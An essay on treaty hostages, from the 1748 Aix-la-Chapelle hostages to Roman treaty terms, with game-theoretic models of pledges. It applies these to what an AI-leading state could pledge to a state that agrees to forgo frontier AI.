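# Hostages as security for promises between states, and what an AI leader could pledge instead

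## What treaty hostages were and what problem they addressed

A treaty hostage is a person whom one ruler or state hands to another, by agreement, as security for a promise. Rulers exchanged such hostages from antiquity until the eighteenth century. One of the last cases between European great powers is also one of the simplest. In October 1748 the *Treaty of Aix la Chapelle* ended the War of the Austrian Succession and required both sides to return their conquests. France held towns and provinces in the Low Countries and undertook to leave them within six weeks of the exchange of ratifications. Britain held Cape Breton, an island off the Atlantic coast of Canada, which was too far away to hand over in that time. The two sides had agreed earlier that all restitutions would happen at the same time. Since distance made that impossible, Article IX obliged King George II to send the French king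 "two persons of rank and consideration", who would stay until reliable news came that Britain had given back the island and its other conquests in the East and West Indies. Britain sent the Earl of Suffolk and Lord Cathcart. *A haunting figure* (Herrmann and Palmieri, 2005) describes them as held in Paris only by their word of honour. Britain returned the island in 1749.

### Hostages, prisoners and captives

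A treaty hostage is handed over under an agreement. Two parties first settle what one of them will do, that party then gives a person as security, and the hostage goes home when the promise has been kept. Other captives can be taken without any such agreement. An army holds a prisoner of war so that he cannot fight again, and no promise is needed. A captor who wants a ransom names the price after the capture, and a kidnapper seizes someone in order to make a demand. The treaty of 1748 also distinguished hostages from prisoners. Article IV named the prisoners of the war and the hostages of the war separately, and sent both groups home without ransom.

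Hostages were given by agreement between states or rulers. The hostage himself, who might be a prince of eight, had no say in it, and often the ruler who gave him had little. Herrmann and Palmieri cite the medievalist Adam Kosto, who points out that givers generally acted under duress, but that both parties still had to recognise the person as a hostage if he was to guarantee anything. The Spartan soldiers whom Athens captured at Sphacteria in 425 BC were not hostages in this sense, because Sparta had never handed them over as security for its word, although Athens used them as leverage to neutralise Sparta's army for four years.

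These distinctions were not always clear in practice. Bennett and Weikert (2016), in *The State of Play*, the opening chapter of a volume on medieval hostageship, stress that a hostage could become a captive and that families got much the same security by fostering out a son or betrothing a daughter.

Historians also differ on how much danger hostages were in. Herrmann and Palmieri write that hostages given by agreement never really feared for their lives, because the code of chivalry protected the bargain. That fits Suffolk and Cathcart well enough, but it is too optimistic for earlier centuries. Bennett and Weikert report that medieval keepers killed, starved and mutilated hostages, and they mention King Cnut, who disfigured the hostages of his father Swein. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the leading legal doctrine held that a hostage risked only his liberty. After a breach, the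 holder could keep detaining him but could not kill him. The danger to the hostage also matters to the giver, who stands to lose whatever the hostage would suffer after a breach.

### The commitment problem

In 1748 France had a signed treaty, and in Article XXIII all eight signatory powers guaranteed to one another that it would be carried out. France still wanted two noblemen as hostages.

Suppose that France leaves the Low Countries on schedule. Britain's allies now have their towns back, and Britain still has Cape Breton. No court can order Britain to hand over the island. France could go to war again, but without the conquests it had just given up. So in the seventh week Britain might do better by keeping the island than by returning it, whatever it sincerely intended in October. Both governments can see this in October, so France has a reason not to leave in the first place, and then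 a peace that both sides want does not happen.

This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and both know this. It can happen even if neither side is lying. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on AI and preventive war, cites the political scientist Robert Powell's result that a coming shift in power can make bargaining collapse into conflict even when each side has complete information about the other. Better treaty wording would therefore not help much, because the promising side lacks a credible commitment, one that the other side believes it will keep. In game theory, a commitment is credible only if keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes.

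A hostage addresses that last condition. He is a pledge, meaning anything of value, human or not, that its owner loses by breaking a promise. Britain was the giver, the party that makes the promise and hands over the pledge. France was the holder, the party that receives the pledge and can return, keep or destroy it. The loss of the pledge after a breach is the forfeit. When the giver could gain by cheating, it must weigh the forfeit against that gain, and the holder can make the same comparison in advance. Negotiators were using a rough version of this idea long before economists worked out how large the forfeit must be and when a holder can be trusted with a pledge.

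In 1748 only Britain gave hostages. France sent none to London because it was to perform first and after six weeks would owe nothing further in Europe. When both parties still have promises to keep, they can exchange hostages. A party that gives hostages without receiving any runs the risk that the holder will keep them even though it has kept its word. Hostages mostly went from the weaker side to the stronger, and givers accepted this risk largely because they had lost. Herrmann and Palmieri describe the hostage as essentially a guarantee offered to a victorious enemy, or sometimes to an ally, and as a sign of submission by the defeated.

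### From antiquity to the eighteenth century

The practice is old and was not limited to Europe. Herrmann and Palmieri begin with ancient Egypt, where high-ranking hostages guaranteed the loyalty of vassal kingdoms. Philip II of Macedon, the father of Alexander the Great, was a hostage in Thebes, and the Roman general Aetius spent part of his youth as a hostage among the Visigoths and then the Huns. Chinese dynasties took hostages from tributary rulers. Bennett and Weikert note that the military elites of Christian and Muslim societies shared the custom in the Middle Ages. Terms could be very long. Jean d'Angoulême, a French count handed over to the English under a treaty of 1412, stayed with them for thirty-three years. In all these periods, hostages had to be of high rank to be accepted. After 1748 the practice became rarer and shifted to the colonies. In 1861, leaders in Haute-Casamance,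 in West Africa, gave France four of their sons to guarantee a peace.

Herrmann and Palmieri attribute the decline of treaty hostages to the rise of the nation-state. While sovereignty belonged to a king and a few great families, a king's son had a value that no other person had. Once sovereignty belonged to the citizens as a body, every citizen was in theory worth the same, and no single citizen could stand for the state. They add that wars became too bitter for a custom that depended on mutual respect. This interpretation is hard to test, but the timing roughly fits. In 1863, the code that Francis Lieber drafted for the Union army in the American Civil War still defined a hostage as a person accepted as a pledge for an agreement, but noted that such hostages had become rare. Victors turned to occupying territory as security for a peace, while armies continued to seize hostages by force.

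### Why states can no longer use people

Until 1949, according to Herrmann and Palmieri, international law did not rule out hostage-taking, especially where it brought a military advantage. Occupying armies used seized civilians to keep towns quiet and to shield convoys. The *Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949*, which protects civilians in the hands of a warring or occupying power, ended the legal uncertainty with a one-sentence article: "The taking of hostages is prohibited." Article 3, which is common to all four Geneva Conventions of that year, contains the same ban for conflicts that are not between states. In 2012, appeal judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić called that ban absolute and applied it to detained fighters as well, according to IRMCT's *Prohibition of hostage-taking*, a digest from the successor to the United Nations war crimes tribunals. ICRC's *Grave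 breaches specified in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* also lists hostage-taking, and states must prosecute or extradite those who commit such breaches.

The Geneva rules cover war and occupation, and the *International Convention Against the Taking of Hostages* (1979), or Hostages Convention, covers other situations. Article 1 defines an offender as anyone who captures or holds a person and threatens to kill, injure or keep holding him in order to make a third party, which may be a state, do or refrain from doing something as a condition of his release. A country that finds a suspect on its territory has to extradite him or put the case to its prosecutors. The convention entered into force on 3 June 1983 and has 176 parties, according to the United Nations' record.

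The drafters had terrorism in mind, and the convention doesn't mention hostages whom a state hands over by consent. Applying it to them is an inference, though a fairly short one. If France today detained two British peers and told London it would hold them until Britain returned an island, it would be detaining people, and threatening to go on detaining them, to make a state act, which is the offence as Article 1 defines it. Even if the peers had volunteered, they would become detainees once France stopped them from leaving, and if they were free to leave they would provide very little security. Someone bound only by his honour, as in 1748, might fall outside the definition, but a modern government seems unlikely to rely on such a pledge for anything important.

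The ordinary meaning of "hostage" has changed along with the law. Linguists dispute whether the word comes from the Latin *hospes*, a host or guest, or *obses*, someone under watch. Only the second sense remains. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines hostages as people detained under threat of death, injury or continued unlawful detention in order to compel a third party. Bennett and Weikert observe that a hostage situation today is always a crisis in which violence is possible, whereas a medieval one was often a long-term social contract. Modern states therefore have to pledge something other than a person.

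### The promise an AI leader would have to make

Suppose one state is the AI leader, meaning that its territory and companies hold the most capable AI systems. Another state, the forgoing state, agrees not to develop frontier AI, the most advanced systems currently possible. In return, it gets benefits and a promise that the leader will not use its advantage against it. What could the leader hand over as a pledge for that promise, and would the pledge still bind the leader after its lead had grown?

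The worst case a forgoing state has to consider is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state holding it could impose its will on all others and keep that position. Patell and Guest define it slightly more formally, following a forthcoming work by Coates, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. A state would gain this advantage through AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Such systems might design new weapons, mount devastating cyberattacks or run highly skilled influence operations, and a small initial lead in building them might compound into a much larger one.

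Researchers dispute whether any of this could amount to a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, for the claim that sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence. They also cite Coates and several other analysts who doubt this, mainly because of the risk of retaliation. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Coates concludes that this is unlikely. The argument is strong for states that have nuclear weapons. It is much less reassuring for a forgoing state that has none, because a leader might be able to coerce it with well short of a decisive advantage.

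Patell and Guest consider the possibility unclear, but point out that governments may act on the fear of it anyway. They discuss how the United States might reassure adversaries who are tempted to attack before it gets too far ahead. A forgoing state is in a similar position to those adversaries, except that it has also agreed to stop competing, and it has to agree before anyone knows which side of the dispute is right.

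The AI leader's promise is harder to secure than Britain's promise to return Cape Breton in almost every respect. Britain's obligation ended when news of the handover reached France, but a promise not to use an advantage never ends, so the leader would never reach the point of having fulfilled it and getting its pledge back. Britain could have gained some islands and trading posts by cheating, and France would have remained a great power with an army. The AI leader might gain complete control over the forgoing state, which may fall further behind each year it keeps its side of the bargain.

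The value of the pledge can also shrink. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that looks very large today may look trivial to the leader later, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. They pair it with a type shift problem, in which the people in office change and so do their aims. A government that means well now may have a successor that does not, and no official has ever held as much power as AI might bring. Concern for reputation ordinarily gives states some reason to keep their promises, but it depends on other states having later chances to punish a breach, and a decisive advantage might remove those chances.

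Custody is also a problem. Hostages usually went from the weaker party to the stronger, but an AI leader would be the stronger party giving a pledge to a weaker one. If the leader becomes able to take its pledge back by force, it no longer risks losing the pledge by breaking its promise.

These assumptions describe the hardest case, and the actual situation may be less difficult. Patell and Guest argue that partial reassurance could be enough if other states doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is about to get one, or that the leader would use it against them. They add that the advantage might be temporary, in which case a commitment would have to last only until other states caught up in AI or gained strength by other means. This possibility is less reassuring for a forgoing state than for most, because it has promised not to try to catch up in AI.

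## Theory: when a pledge makes a promise believable

After the Second World War, economists explained for the first time in general terms why giving hostages should work. They started from the apparent paradox that a party can gain by giving up some of its own options.

### Gaining by binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a man wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, so he can ignore the buyer's announcement that he will never go above $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house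 is worth to him. The seller now has reason to believe he will refuse, and can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

The house buyer binds himself to get a larger share of a deal that would probably have happened anyway. A promise commits its maker to the other party, and can make possible a deal that would otherwise fail. Schelling points out that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that can't be sued will have trouble borrowing, because lenders couldn't force it to repay. States are mostly in the same position as that firm when they deal with one another.

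Schelling's most extreme example is a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise not to, and may even mean it, but nothing would hold him to his word once he was free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could give the kidnapper material for blackmail, either by confessing to something disgraceful he has done or, if he has nothing to confess, by doing something disgraceful in front of him.

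The secret is then a pledge. Its disclosure would hurt the prisoner badly, and it is of little use to the kidnapper except for blackmail. It also works for as long as the prisoner has something to lose, which is important because a promise of silence has no end date. Schelling mentions treaty hostages only in a footnote: "In an earlier age, hostages were exchanged." The footnote accompanies a remark that two countries wanting to keep an island out of military use may have to ruin it to be sure of each other.

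### The Trust Game

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), the sociologist Werner Raub analyses problems like the kidnapper's with a standard model called the Trust Game. One party decides whether to trust the other. If it does, the other decides whether to honour or abuse that trust.

France and Britain in 1748 fit this pattern. France had to decide whether to leave the Low Countries, and Britain would then decide whether to return Cape Breton. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything each government cared about, including its honour. The letters are the usual labels for the payoffs.

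| Outcome | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| France stays and there is no deal | 0 (P) | 0 (P) |
| France leaves and Britain returns the island | 10 (R) | 10 (R) |
| France leaves and Britain keeps the island | −10 (S) | 16 (T) |

Only the order of the figures matters. France does best if it trusts Britain and Britain honours the trust, and worst if Britain abuses it. Britain prefers an honoured deal to no deal, and cheating to both.

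To solve the game, we start with the last move. If France has already left, Britain gets 10 by returning the island and 16 by keeping it, so it keeps it. France can foresee this. Leaving would therefore give France −10, while staying gives it 0, so it stays. Both sides end up with 0, although an outcome worth 10 to each was available. This is the simplest form of the commitment problem.

Raub notes that parties who expect to meet again can often manage without a pledge, because each can punish cheating later by refusing to cooperate. That threat is not enough when the parties meet only once, or when one chance to cheat is so attractive that no later punishment outweighs it, as it would be for a party with a decisive strategic advantage.

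### Adding a pledge

Now let Britain move first and hand France a pledge, which Britain loses if and only if France leaves and Britain then keeps the island. Write K for what the pledge is worth to Britain. Cheating now brings Britain T − K and keeping its word still brings R. Britain keeps its word if R is larger than T − K, or in other words if

K > T − R.

The right-hand side is the temptation, which is what the giver gains by breaking the promise, not counting any loss of the pledge. Raub credits this result to his 1996 work with Jeroen Weesie.

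Here Britain's temptation to cheat is 16 − 10 = 6. If the pledge is worth 8 to Britain, cheating brings 16 − 8 = 8 and honesty brings 10, so Britain returns the island. France foresees this and leaves. Britain, expecting France to leave, hands over the pledge willingly, since 10 is better than the 0 it would get without a deal. It then gets the pledge back, so it loses nothing by giving it. If the pledge is worth only 4, cheating still brings 12, which is more than honesty brings, so France stays where it is.

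A pledge prevents a breach if the giver would lose more by forfeiting it than it would gain from the breach, at least as long as the forfeit is certain. A pledge worth 8 to Britain is enough because Britain has only 6 to gain, even though a breach would leave France 20 points worse off than an honoured deal. Neither the harm to France nor the value France places on the pledge affects the condition.

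It seldom is. Let q be the probability that a breach actually costs the giver its pledge. If the giver judges risks by their average outcome, cheating now brings T − qK, and the condition becomes

qK > T − R.

With an even chance of forfeit, a temptation of 6 calls for a pledge worth more than 12. With one chance in ten it has to be worth more than 60. Several things must all happen before the giver loses anything. The holder has to notice the breach, it must still have the pledge in its hands, and it must choose to carry out the forfeit. If these have chances of 90, 80 and 50 per cent, q is only 36 per cent, and the pledge must be worth nearly 17. If any one of them has no chance at all, no pledge is large enough. (A father may weigh a risk to his son quite differently from a banker weighing a risk to a deposit, so the multiplication is a rough guide.)

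The simple model sets no upper limit on the size of a pledge, because an honest giver always gets it back. Raub counts this among the model's faults. In reality, a giver that keeps its word can still lose the pledge through bad luck or through expropriation, when the holder refuses to return it. If e is the probability of such a loss, keeping the promise is worth R − eK. The pledge then deters cheating only if (q − e)K > T − R, and the giver agrees to hand it over only if eK < R − P, meaning that its expected loss is smaller than its gain from the deal.

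With q at 60 per cent, a pledge worth anything between 12 and 100 will work if an honest Britain would lose it one time in ten. If Britain would lose it three times in ten, the range shrinks to between 20 and about 33. At four times in ten, no pledge works, because it would have to be worth more than 30 to deter and Britain would refuse to risk anything worth more than 25. Raub's fuller model, which allows for bad luck but treats the holder's conduct less directly, also has an upper limit on the value of the pledge that depends on the giver's gain from the deal.

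### Binding, compensating and signalling

A pledge has what Raub calls a binding effect, because the giver would lose something by cheating. It can also compensate the holder after a breach and signal beforehand what sort of party the giver is. Raub's example is a firm that pays to train a new employee, who may then leave for a competitor. The employee can sign a contract to repay part of the training costs if he quits early, or he can buy a house near the office. Both give him something to lose by leaving, but the firm gets money only from the contract. Buying the house may still show that he has no other offer in prospect.

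A pledge fails to bind when the temptation to break the promise is larger than the expected forfeit. This can be true from the start, or become true later if the temptation grows or the pledge loses value. If the temptation were 6 in the first year and doubled every year, a pledge worth 20 would hold for two years and fail in the third, when the temptation reached 24.

Compensation makes it safer for one party to trust the other. If France received something worth 10 to it whenever Britain cheated, it could leave the Low Countries without trusting Britain at all, because being cheated would leave it no worse off than having no deal. A smaller payment would still reduce how confident France needs to be. Without compensation, France should leave only if it thinks Britain is more likely than not to keep its word, but with compensation of 5, a one-in-three chance is enough. Raub finds that compensation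 matters most where things can go wrong without anybody cheating. In laboratory experiments, compensation had a strong effect on trust.

A pledge cannot work as compensation when nothing the holder could receive would make up for the broken promise. A state that has lost its independence has little use for a payment, and the party that dominates it could take the money back. Similarly, the two British noblemen sent to Paris after the 1748 peace as security for the return of Cape Breton Island would have been poor compensation if Britain had kept the island.

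Giving a pledge doesn't by itself signal good faith. A party that plans to cheat expects to lose its pledge, but the payoffs above show that it would still give one. If the pledge is worth less than the temptation, the cheat gives it, breaks the promise, and still ends up better off than an honest party. If the pledge is worth more, the cheat gives it and keeps the promise. The holder therefore can't tell from the pledge which kind of party gave it.

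A pledge can signal reliability only if giving it is worse for an unreliable party than for a reliable one. For example, an employee who secretly expects an offer from a distant firm weakens his bargaining position with that firm if he buys a house near his current job. An employee who expects no other offer doesn't face that disadvantage. The pledge distinguishes the two only if the added disadvantage is large enough to deter the unreliable party, while the reliable one can still bear to give the pledge. Even then, it is evidence only about the government that gave it, not its successors.

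### Precious to the giver, useless to the holder

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) reworks his 1983 article, which brought hostages into the economics of contracts. He imagines a manufacturer that has to buy special equipment to serve one customer, who can still cancel the order. To apply his formulas, suppose the equipment costs 0.1 and is worthless for anything else, making the product costs another 0.3, and the product is equally likely to turn out to be worth any amount from 0 to 1 to the customer.

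If the customer can cancel for free, the manufacturer has to charge 0.5 to break even, and the customer cancels half the time. If the customer posts a pledge of 0.1, which he forfeits to the manufacturer if he cancels, the price falls to 0.4. He now cancels 30 per cent of the time, exactly when the product is worth less to him than it costs to make. His average gain rises from 0.125 to 0.145, after subtracting the pledges he loses. So a party may give a pledge because it gets a better deal in return, not only because it has been defeated and must submit to terms.

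On this reasoning the ideal pledge is money, because it is worth the same to both sides, but that also gives the holder a reason to want a breach. Williamson lists ways the holder could cause one. A supplier who holds the pledge can keep to the letter of the contract while withholding information or help the customer needs, until the customer gives up. He can claim to have bought equipment when he hasn't. Since no contract covers everything, he can also use the gaps to haggle.

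The economist David Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, illustrates the same difficulty with a sale of rice. A buyer orders a hundred bushels at ten dollars each for delivery in a month. The seller fears the buyer will back out, so he asks for a deposit. He is then tempted to keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller pays a deposit instead, the buyer has a new reason to refuse delivery. Friedman's solution is for the buyer to leave his eldest son with the seller, who gains nothing by keeping a boy the buyer would hate to lose.

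Williamson gives the example of a king with two daughters, whom everyone knows he loves equally. If he has to give one as a hostage, he should give the ugly one, because losing her would hurt him just as much and the holder has less reason to keep her. Scott (1989), in *Rethinking the Regulation of Coercive Creditor Remedies*, a study of consumer loans, uses a "puny prince" instead. If a king sends a member of his court, the other side may suspect that he secretly dislikes the man. If he sends his most fearsome warrior, whose value is obvious, the other side may want to keep him. A sickly son whom the king loves avoids both problems. Scott's modern equivalents are family heirlooms and household goods, which are worth much more to a borrower than they would sell for.

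Kronman's *Contract Law and the State of Nature* (1985) considers how people can secure promises where no state enforces them, and distinguishes two sorts of pledge, hostages and collateral. As Parisi (2017) explains the terms, a hostage is valuable to the giver and of little or no value to the holder, while both sides generally value collateral about equally. A wedding ring can be a hostage, and a chest of gold is collateral. Collateral compensates the holder if the promise is broken, but it also tempts the holder to keep it even if the promise is kept. A hostage removes most of that temptation but doesn't compensate the holder.

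In the story of the king's daughters, Williamson recommends pledging the ugly daughter only for screening, where the holder wants to tell good risks from bad. Writers who repeat the story often leave out this restriction. Where the holder fears that the giver will back out later, Williamson concludes that the pledge should be worth as much to the holder as to the giver. In his model, customers sometimes cancel for good reasons and the manufacturer needs to recover his costs. His conclusion applies less to a treaty that neither side should ever break, because the pledge's main purpose there is to prevent a breach, and compensation for one is secondary.

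One drawback of a pledge that only the giver values is that the holder has to estimate how much the giver values it. Parisi notes that such things may have no market price to go by. Friedman illustrates the risk of misjudging that value with the Norse story of the wolf Fenrir, who let the gods tie him up only after the god Tyr put his right hand between the wolf's jaws. When the gods did not untie him, Fenrir bit off the hand without hesitation, but he remained bound because the gods valued his captivity more than Tyr's hand.

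### Pledges on both sides

Expropriation is also a promise problem, with the roles reversed. The holder has in effect promised to return the pledge, and the giver has no security for that promise. A mutual exchange of pledges can provide that security if the holder values the pledge it gave at more than it would gain by keeping the one it received. If France valued its British hostages at 5, Britain would want French hostages whom France valued at more than 5.

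In Williamson's own version of mutual exchange, neither side hands anything over. Two firms each invest in equipment that is useful only for supplying the other. Each firm keeps its own equipment, which loses its value if the trade ends, so neither holds anything of the other's that it could steal. In his example, a product costs 1 to make and sells for 2. A firm that only buys will refuse delivery whenever the product is worth slightly less than 2 to it, although the seller would have gained 1 from the sale. If each firm sells to the other, and both know that a refusal ends the trade in both directions, the firm will accept a small loss as a buyer to keep its profit as a seller.

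Williamson applies this to Canadian oil companies. Imperial supplied Shell in the Maritime provinces and received oil products from Shell in Montreal. Government investigators thought such swaps restricted competition, and company documents partly supported this view, since Imperial had set a price penalty that would apply if Shell grew too fast. Williamson's explanation is plausible, but the case doesn't prove it, because two firms that depend on each other may be protecting a useful investment, limiting competition, or both.

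Mutual exchange makes expropriation less likely, but it may also make the forfeit less likely. If Britain breaks its word while each side still holds the other's hostages, France has more reason to hold back from carrying out the forfeit than if it had given none, because Britain can retaliate against the French hostages. Nuclear strategists, who described whole populations as hostages of this kind, faced the same problem. The problem is smaller when the loss follows directly from the end of the relationship, as with the firms' equipment, because nobody has to decide to inflict it.

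### Will the holder carry out the forfeit?

In the model, a giver who breaks the promise automatically loses the pledge. In reality, somebody has to carry out the penalty, even though harming the pledge will not undo the breach.

Suppose Britain has kept the island and France has the two noblemen. Punishing them gains France nothing and might bring scandal or a new war. If France considers only future consequences, it sends them home. Britain can expect this, so the probability of forfeit is zero, and even hostages whom Britain values very highly secure nothing. Scott finds the same weakness in loans secured on household goods. Repossessing the goods may cost the lender more than he can sell them for, and a borrower who knows this has less to fear.

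Choosing a pledge that is useless to the holder makes it safer from expropriation, but also gives the holder less reason to carry out the forfeit. *Williamson (1983)* (2016), a page of examination notes on the original article, dismisses its argument roughly on the grounds that the holder will execute or return the hostages depending on which is the better move at the time. This dismissal is too quick, because the parties can arrange matters in advance so that carrying out the forfeit is the better move. But the notes are right that a particular arrangement works only if the holder will be better off carrying out the forfeit when the time comes.

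Instead of returning or destroying the pledge, the holder can also sell it back. Say the noblemen are worth 8 to Britain and nothing to France. After a breach, any ransom below 8 leaves both sides better off than a forfeit would. If they split the difference, Britain pays 4 and ends up with 16 − 4 = 12, which is more than the 10 it would have had for keeping its word. So a pledge can pass the test of K > T − R and still fail to deter a breach. With an even split, it would have to be worth more than 12 to Britain. Bargaining can break down, though. Scott cites the law professor William Whitford, who claims that lenders and borrowers often reach no settlement even when both would gain from one. Fear of such a deadlock gives the giver more reason to keep its promise, but it is a weak basis for a treaty.

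Matters are worse if the holder can demand a ransom from a giver that has kept its promise. Suppose France asks for 4 whether or not the island has come back. Britain then gets 6 if it is honest and 12 if it cheats, so the temptation is 6, the same as without a pledge. A pledge deters cheating only to the extent that what happens to it depends on what the giver does. The kidnapper's secret has this defect, because he can blackmail a prisoner who has kept silent for years, and the prisoner can't take the confession back.

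One reply is that the holder has a reputation to protect. A lender with thousands of borrowers may repossess a worthless sofa at a loss because the other borrowers will hear of it, and Scott argues that a fixed rule of doing so can pay for itself. An empire holding hostages from a dozen neighbours is in a similar position. Reputation can also deter the holder from expropriating the pledge, since nobody will give a second pledge to a holder that wrongly kept the first. But Schelling observes that a party can stake its reputation only if there is some continuity between the present matter and later ones. A state that holds one pledge from one overwhelmingly strong partner has few later matters in which its reputation would count.

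The parties can also make it harder for the holder to reconsider imposing the penalty. Schelling recommends tying a penalty to visible acts and precise limits, even somewhat arbitrary ones, such as penalizing someone for carrying a weapon rather than for using it. If the limits are vague, both sides will welcome an excuse to say that no breach has occurred. But precise limits without exceptions also raise the chance of losing a pledge through no fault of one's own, as when a borrower defaults because he has lost his job and the lender would rather not punish him.

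Small steps make the holder's decision easier. Schelling writes that a recipient may not believe a threat to cut off all foreign aid, because carrying it out would be so painful for both sides. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it at first, a few cuts may persuade it without much damage. The same method works for promises. If two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, they can pay in many small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one. A giver could likewise get its pledge back in portions as it keeps its promise. These methods work only if the breach also comes in steps, so they don't help against a giver that can behave perfectly until one decisive move.

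If the forfeit happens automatically, the holder doesn't have to decide whether to impose it. The employee with the house near the office loses by leaving, without the firm doing anything. For pledges of money, the economist Richard Holden and a co-author propose smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that transfer a payment when a stated condition occurs. Ordinary penalty clauses can be renegotiated and courts dislike them, but Holden and his co-author argue that a program could impose the penalty without a court. The program still needs reliable information that a breach has occurred, and it can only dispose of assets that it controls. The best of these solutions is a pledge that the breach itself destroys, because it needs no custodian and gives nobody a means of extortion, but for many promises between states such a pledge may not exist.

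The remaining possibility is a third party. Scott's lender can hire a collector who earns a fee for every repossession and therefore wants to carry it out. In an escrow, the third party holds the pledge and releases it on agreed conditions, which also protects the giver from expropriation. Schelling's house example shows the weakness of such arrangements, since the seller can find the person who took the buyer's bet and pay him a modest sum to cancel it. A third party is useful only if it is hard to contact, or if its business depends on never renegotiating. Between states, it must also be beyond the reach of the giver's army.

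### Six conditions for judging a pledge

Theory gives the following conditions for judging any historical or proposed pledge. A larger pledge can sometimes make up for a partial failure of one condition, but not for a complete failure of custody, observation or forfeit.

- Value to the giver. Losing the pledge must cost the people who decide on the breach more than they would gain from it, with a margin for the chance that they escape the forfeit. A king who has other sons, or who dislikes this one, may not meet the condition.
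- Low value to the holder. The holder should gain little by keeping or exploiting the pledge when the giver has kept its word. If the pledge is valuable to both, something else has to protect the giver, such as a pledge in return or an escrow.
- Secure custody. The giver must be unable to recover the pledge by force, theft or pressure on whoever has it, including after it has broken the promise.
- Observable breach. The holder, or the third party, must be able to tell a breach from honest conduct and from bad luck, and soon enough for the forfeit to matter.
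- Credible forfeit. When the breach comes, carrying out the forfeit must be better for the holder than forgiving it or selling the pledge back, unless the loss happens without anyone's decision.
- Value that lasts as long as the promise. The expected forfeit must exceed the temptation at every point until the giver has nothing left to perform. For a promise without an end date, that means indefinitely.

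## Ancient treaties: the surviving record of Greek and Roman hostages

Greek and Roman historians left enough scattered reports of hostages to compare the theory with practice. *Hostages in Republican Rome* (Walker 2005), a 1980 doctoral thesis that Harvard's Center for Hellenic Studies later published online, collects 257 incidents. In the preface, Walker describes searching all the ancient sources that came to hand on the Roman Republic, from its founding to the death of Augustus in AD 14. The collection includes Greek, Carthaginian and Gallic cases where the same ancient writers mention them, so it covers Rome much more fully than classical Greece. Some of the incidents are legends, and Walker counts 218 as historical.

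These incidents are not a random sample, so any count based on them will overrepresent escapes, betrayals and princes. Some detail beyond the exchange of hostages survives for 63.3 per cent of them, and ancient writers often recorded a detail because it was unusual. Walker found no explicit account of hostages going home because their side had done what the original agreement required, although this must have happened often.

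In the opening chapter, *Meaning and Purpose of Hostageship in the Greco-Roman World*, Walker sorts the incidents into four groups. In the first, two states of roughly equal strength exchanged hostages. In the second, by far the largest, one state gave hostages to another under a formal agreement. In the third, generals, mercenaries and factions in civil wars gave them privately, sometimes only for the few hours that a conference lasted. In the fourth, captors seized people, who were therefore not treaty hostages. Roman writers generally used *obses* for a person given by agreement, and a phrase like "in place of a hostage" for a person who was seized.

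### Who went as a hostage

*The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World*, the chapter on treaty terms, gives counts by sex and age for the incidents where these details are known from the sources. The counts cover all four groups, including seizures.

| Holder | Sex known | Men or boys only | Age group known | Children | Adults | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 44 | 36 | 42 | 15 | 21 | 6 |
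| Roman | 31 | 28 | 46 | 24 | 18 | 4 |
| Other | 9 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

A "child" here is anyone still under another person's authority, and some may have been as old as forty. Rome's preference for children is clearest in formal treaties, where 17 of 22 incidents involved children and only 4 involved adults. Walker suggests that taking the leaders' children leaves the same people in power with something to lose. Leaders who are themselves taken hostage will be replaced, and their successors may regard them as rivals whom they don't mind endangering. Taking children therefore meets the checklist's condition that the loss fall on those who decide whether to break the promise.

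The same reasoning explains the numbers, which usually lay between 20 and 600. Antiochus III, who ruled an empire from Syria, gave Rome twenty hostages, and so did each of several small cities on the Greek island of Cephallenia. Mark Antony took only two from the king of Commagene in 38 BC. A few years later his rival Octavian, the future Augustus, took 700 from the Dalmatians, who were divided into many independent tribes. A king's son could secure a kingdom by himself, whereas an oligarchy had to supply members of many families. Walker thinks this kind of control was almost impossible over a democracy, which is close to the reason Herrmann and Palmieri give for the decline of hostages in modern Europe. (Some of the figures are suspect. Three hundred was the traditional number in legend, and only one historical case of it, at Carthage in 149 BC, has firm contemporary support.)

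The holder usually made sure that the hostages came from the highest rank of their society. In at least eleven of Walker's twelve relevant cases of one-sided treaties, the holder chose or approved the hostages. A ruler who could pick his own hostages would be tempted to send a rival or someone unimportant, so Roman generals who knew enough about local politics asked for people by name. A ruler could also send impostors, as the Italian commander Popaedius Silo reportedly did when he handed over slave children in place of his own while he prepared to fight.

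### The terms Rome set

The best-recorded hostage clauses come from three treaties that Rome imposed on defeated enemies between 201 and 188 BC. One of these enemies was the Aetolian League, a federation in central Greece.

| | Carthage, 201 BC | Aetolian League, 189 BC | Antiochus III, 188 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 or 150 (sources differ) | 40 | 20 |
| Age | 14 to 30 | 12 to 40 | 18 to 40 or 45 |
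| Replacement | no clause survives | any who died | every three years, except the king's son |
| Length of service | no clause survives | six years | no clause survives |
| Indemnity | fifty yearly payments | six yearly payments | paid off in 173 BC |

The Aetolian treaty exempted the League's general, its cavalry commander and its public secretary, as well as anyone who had already been a hostage at Rome.

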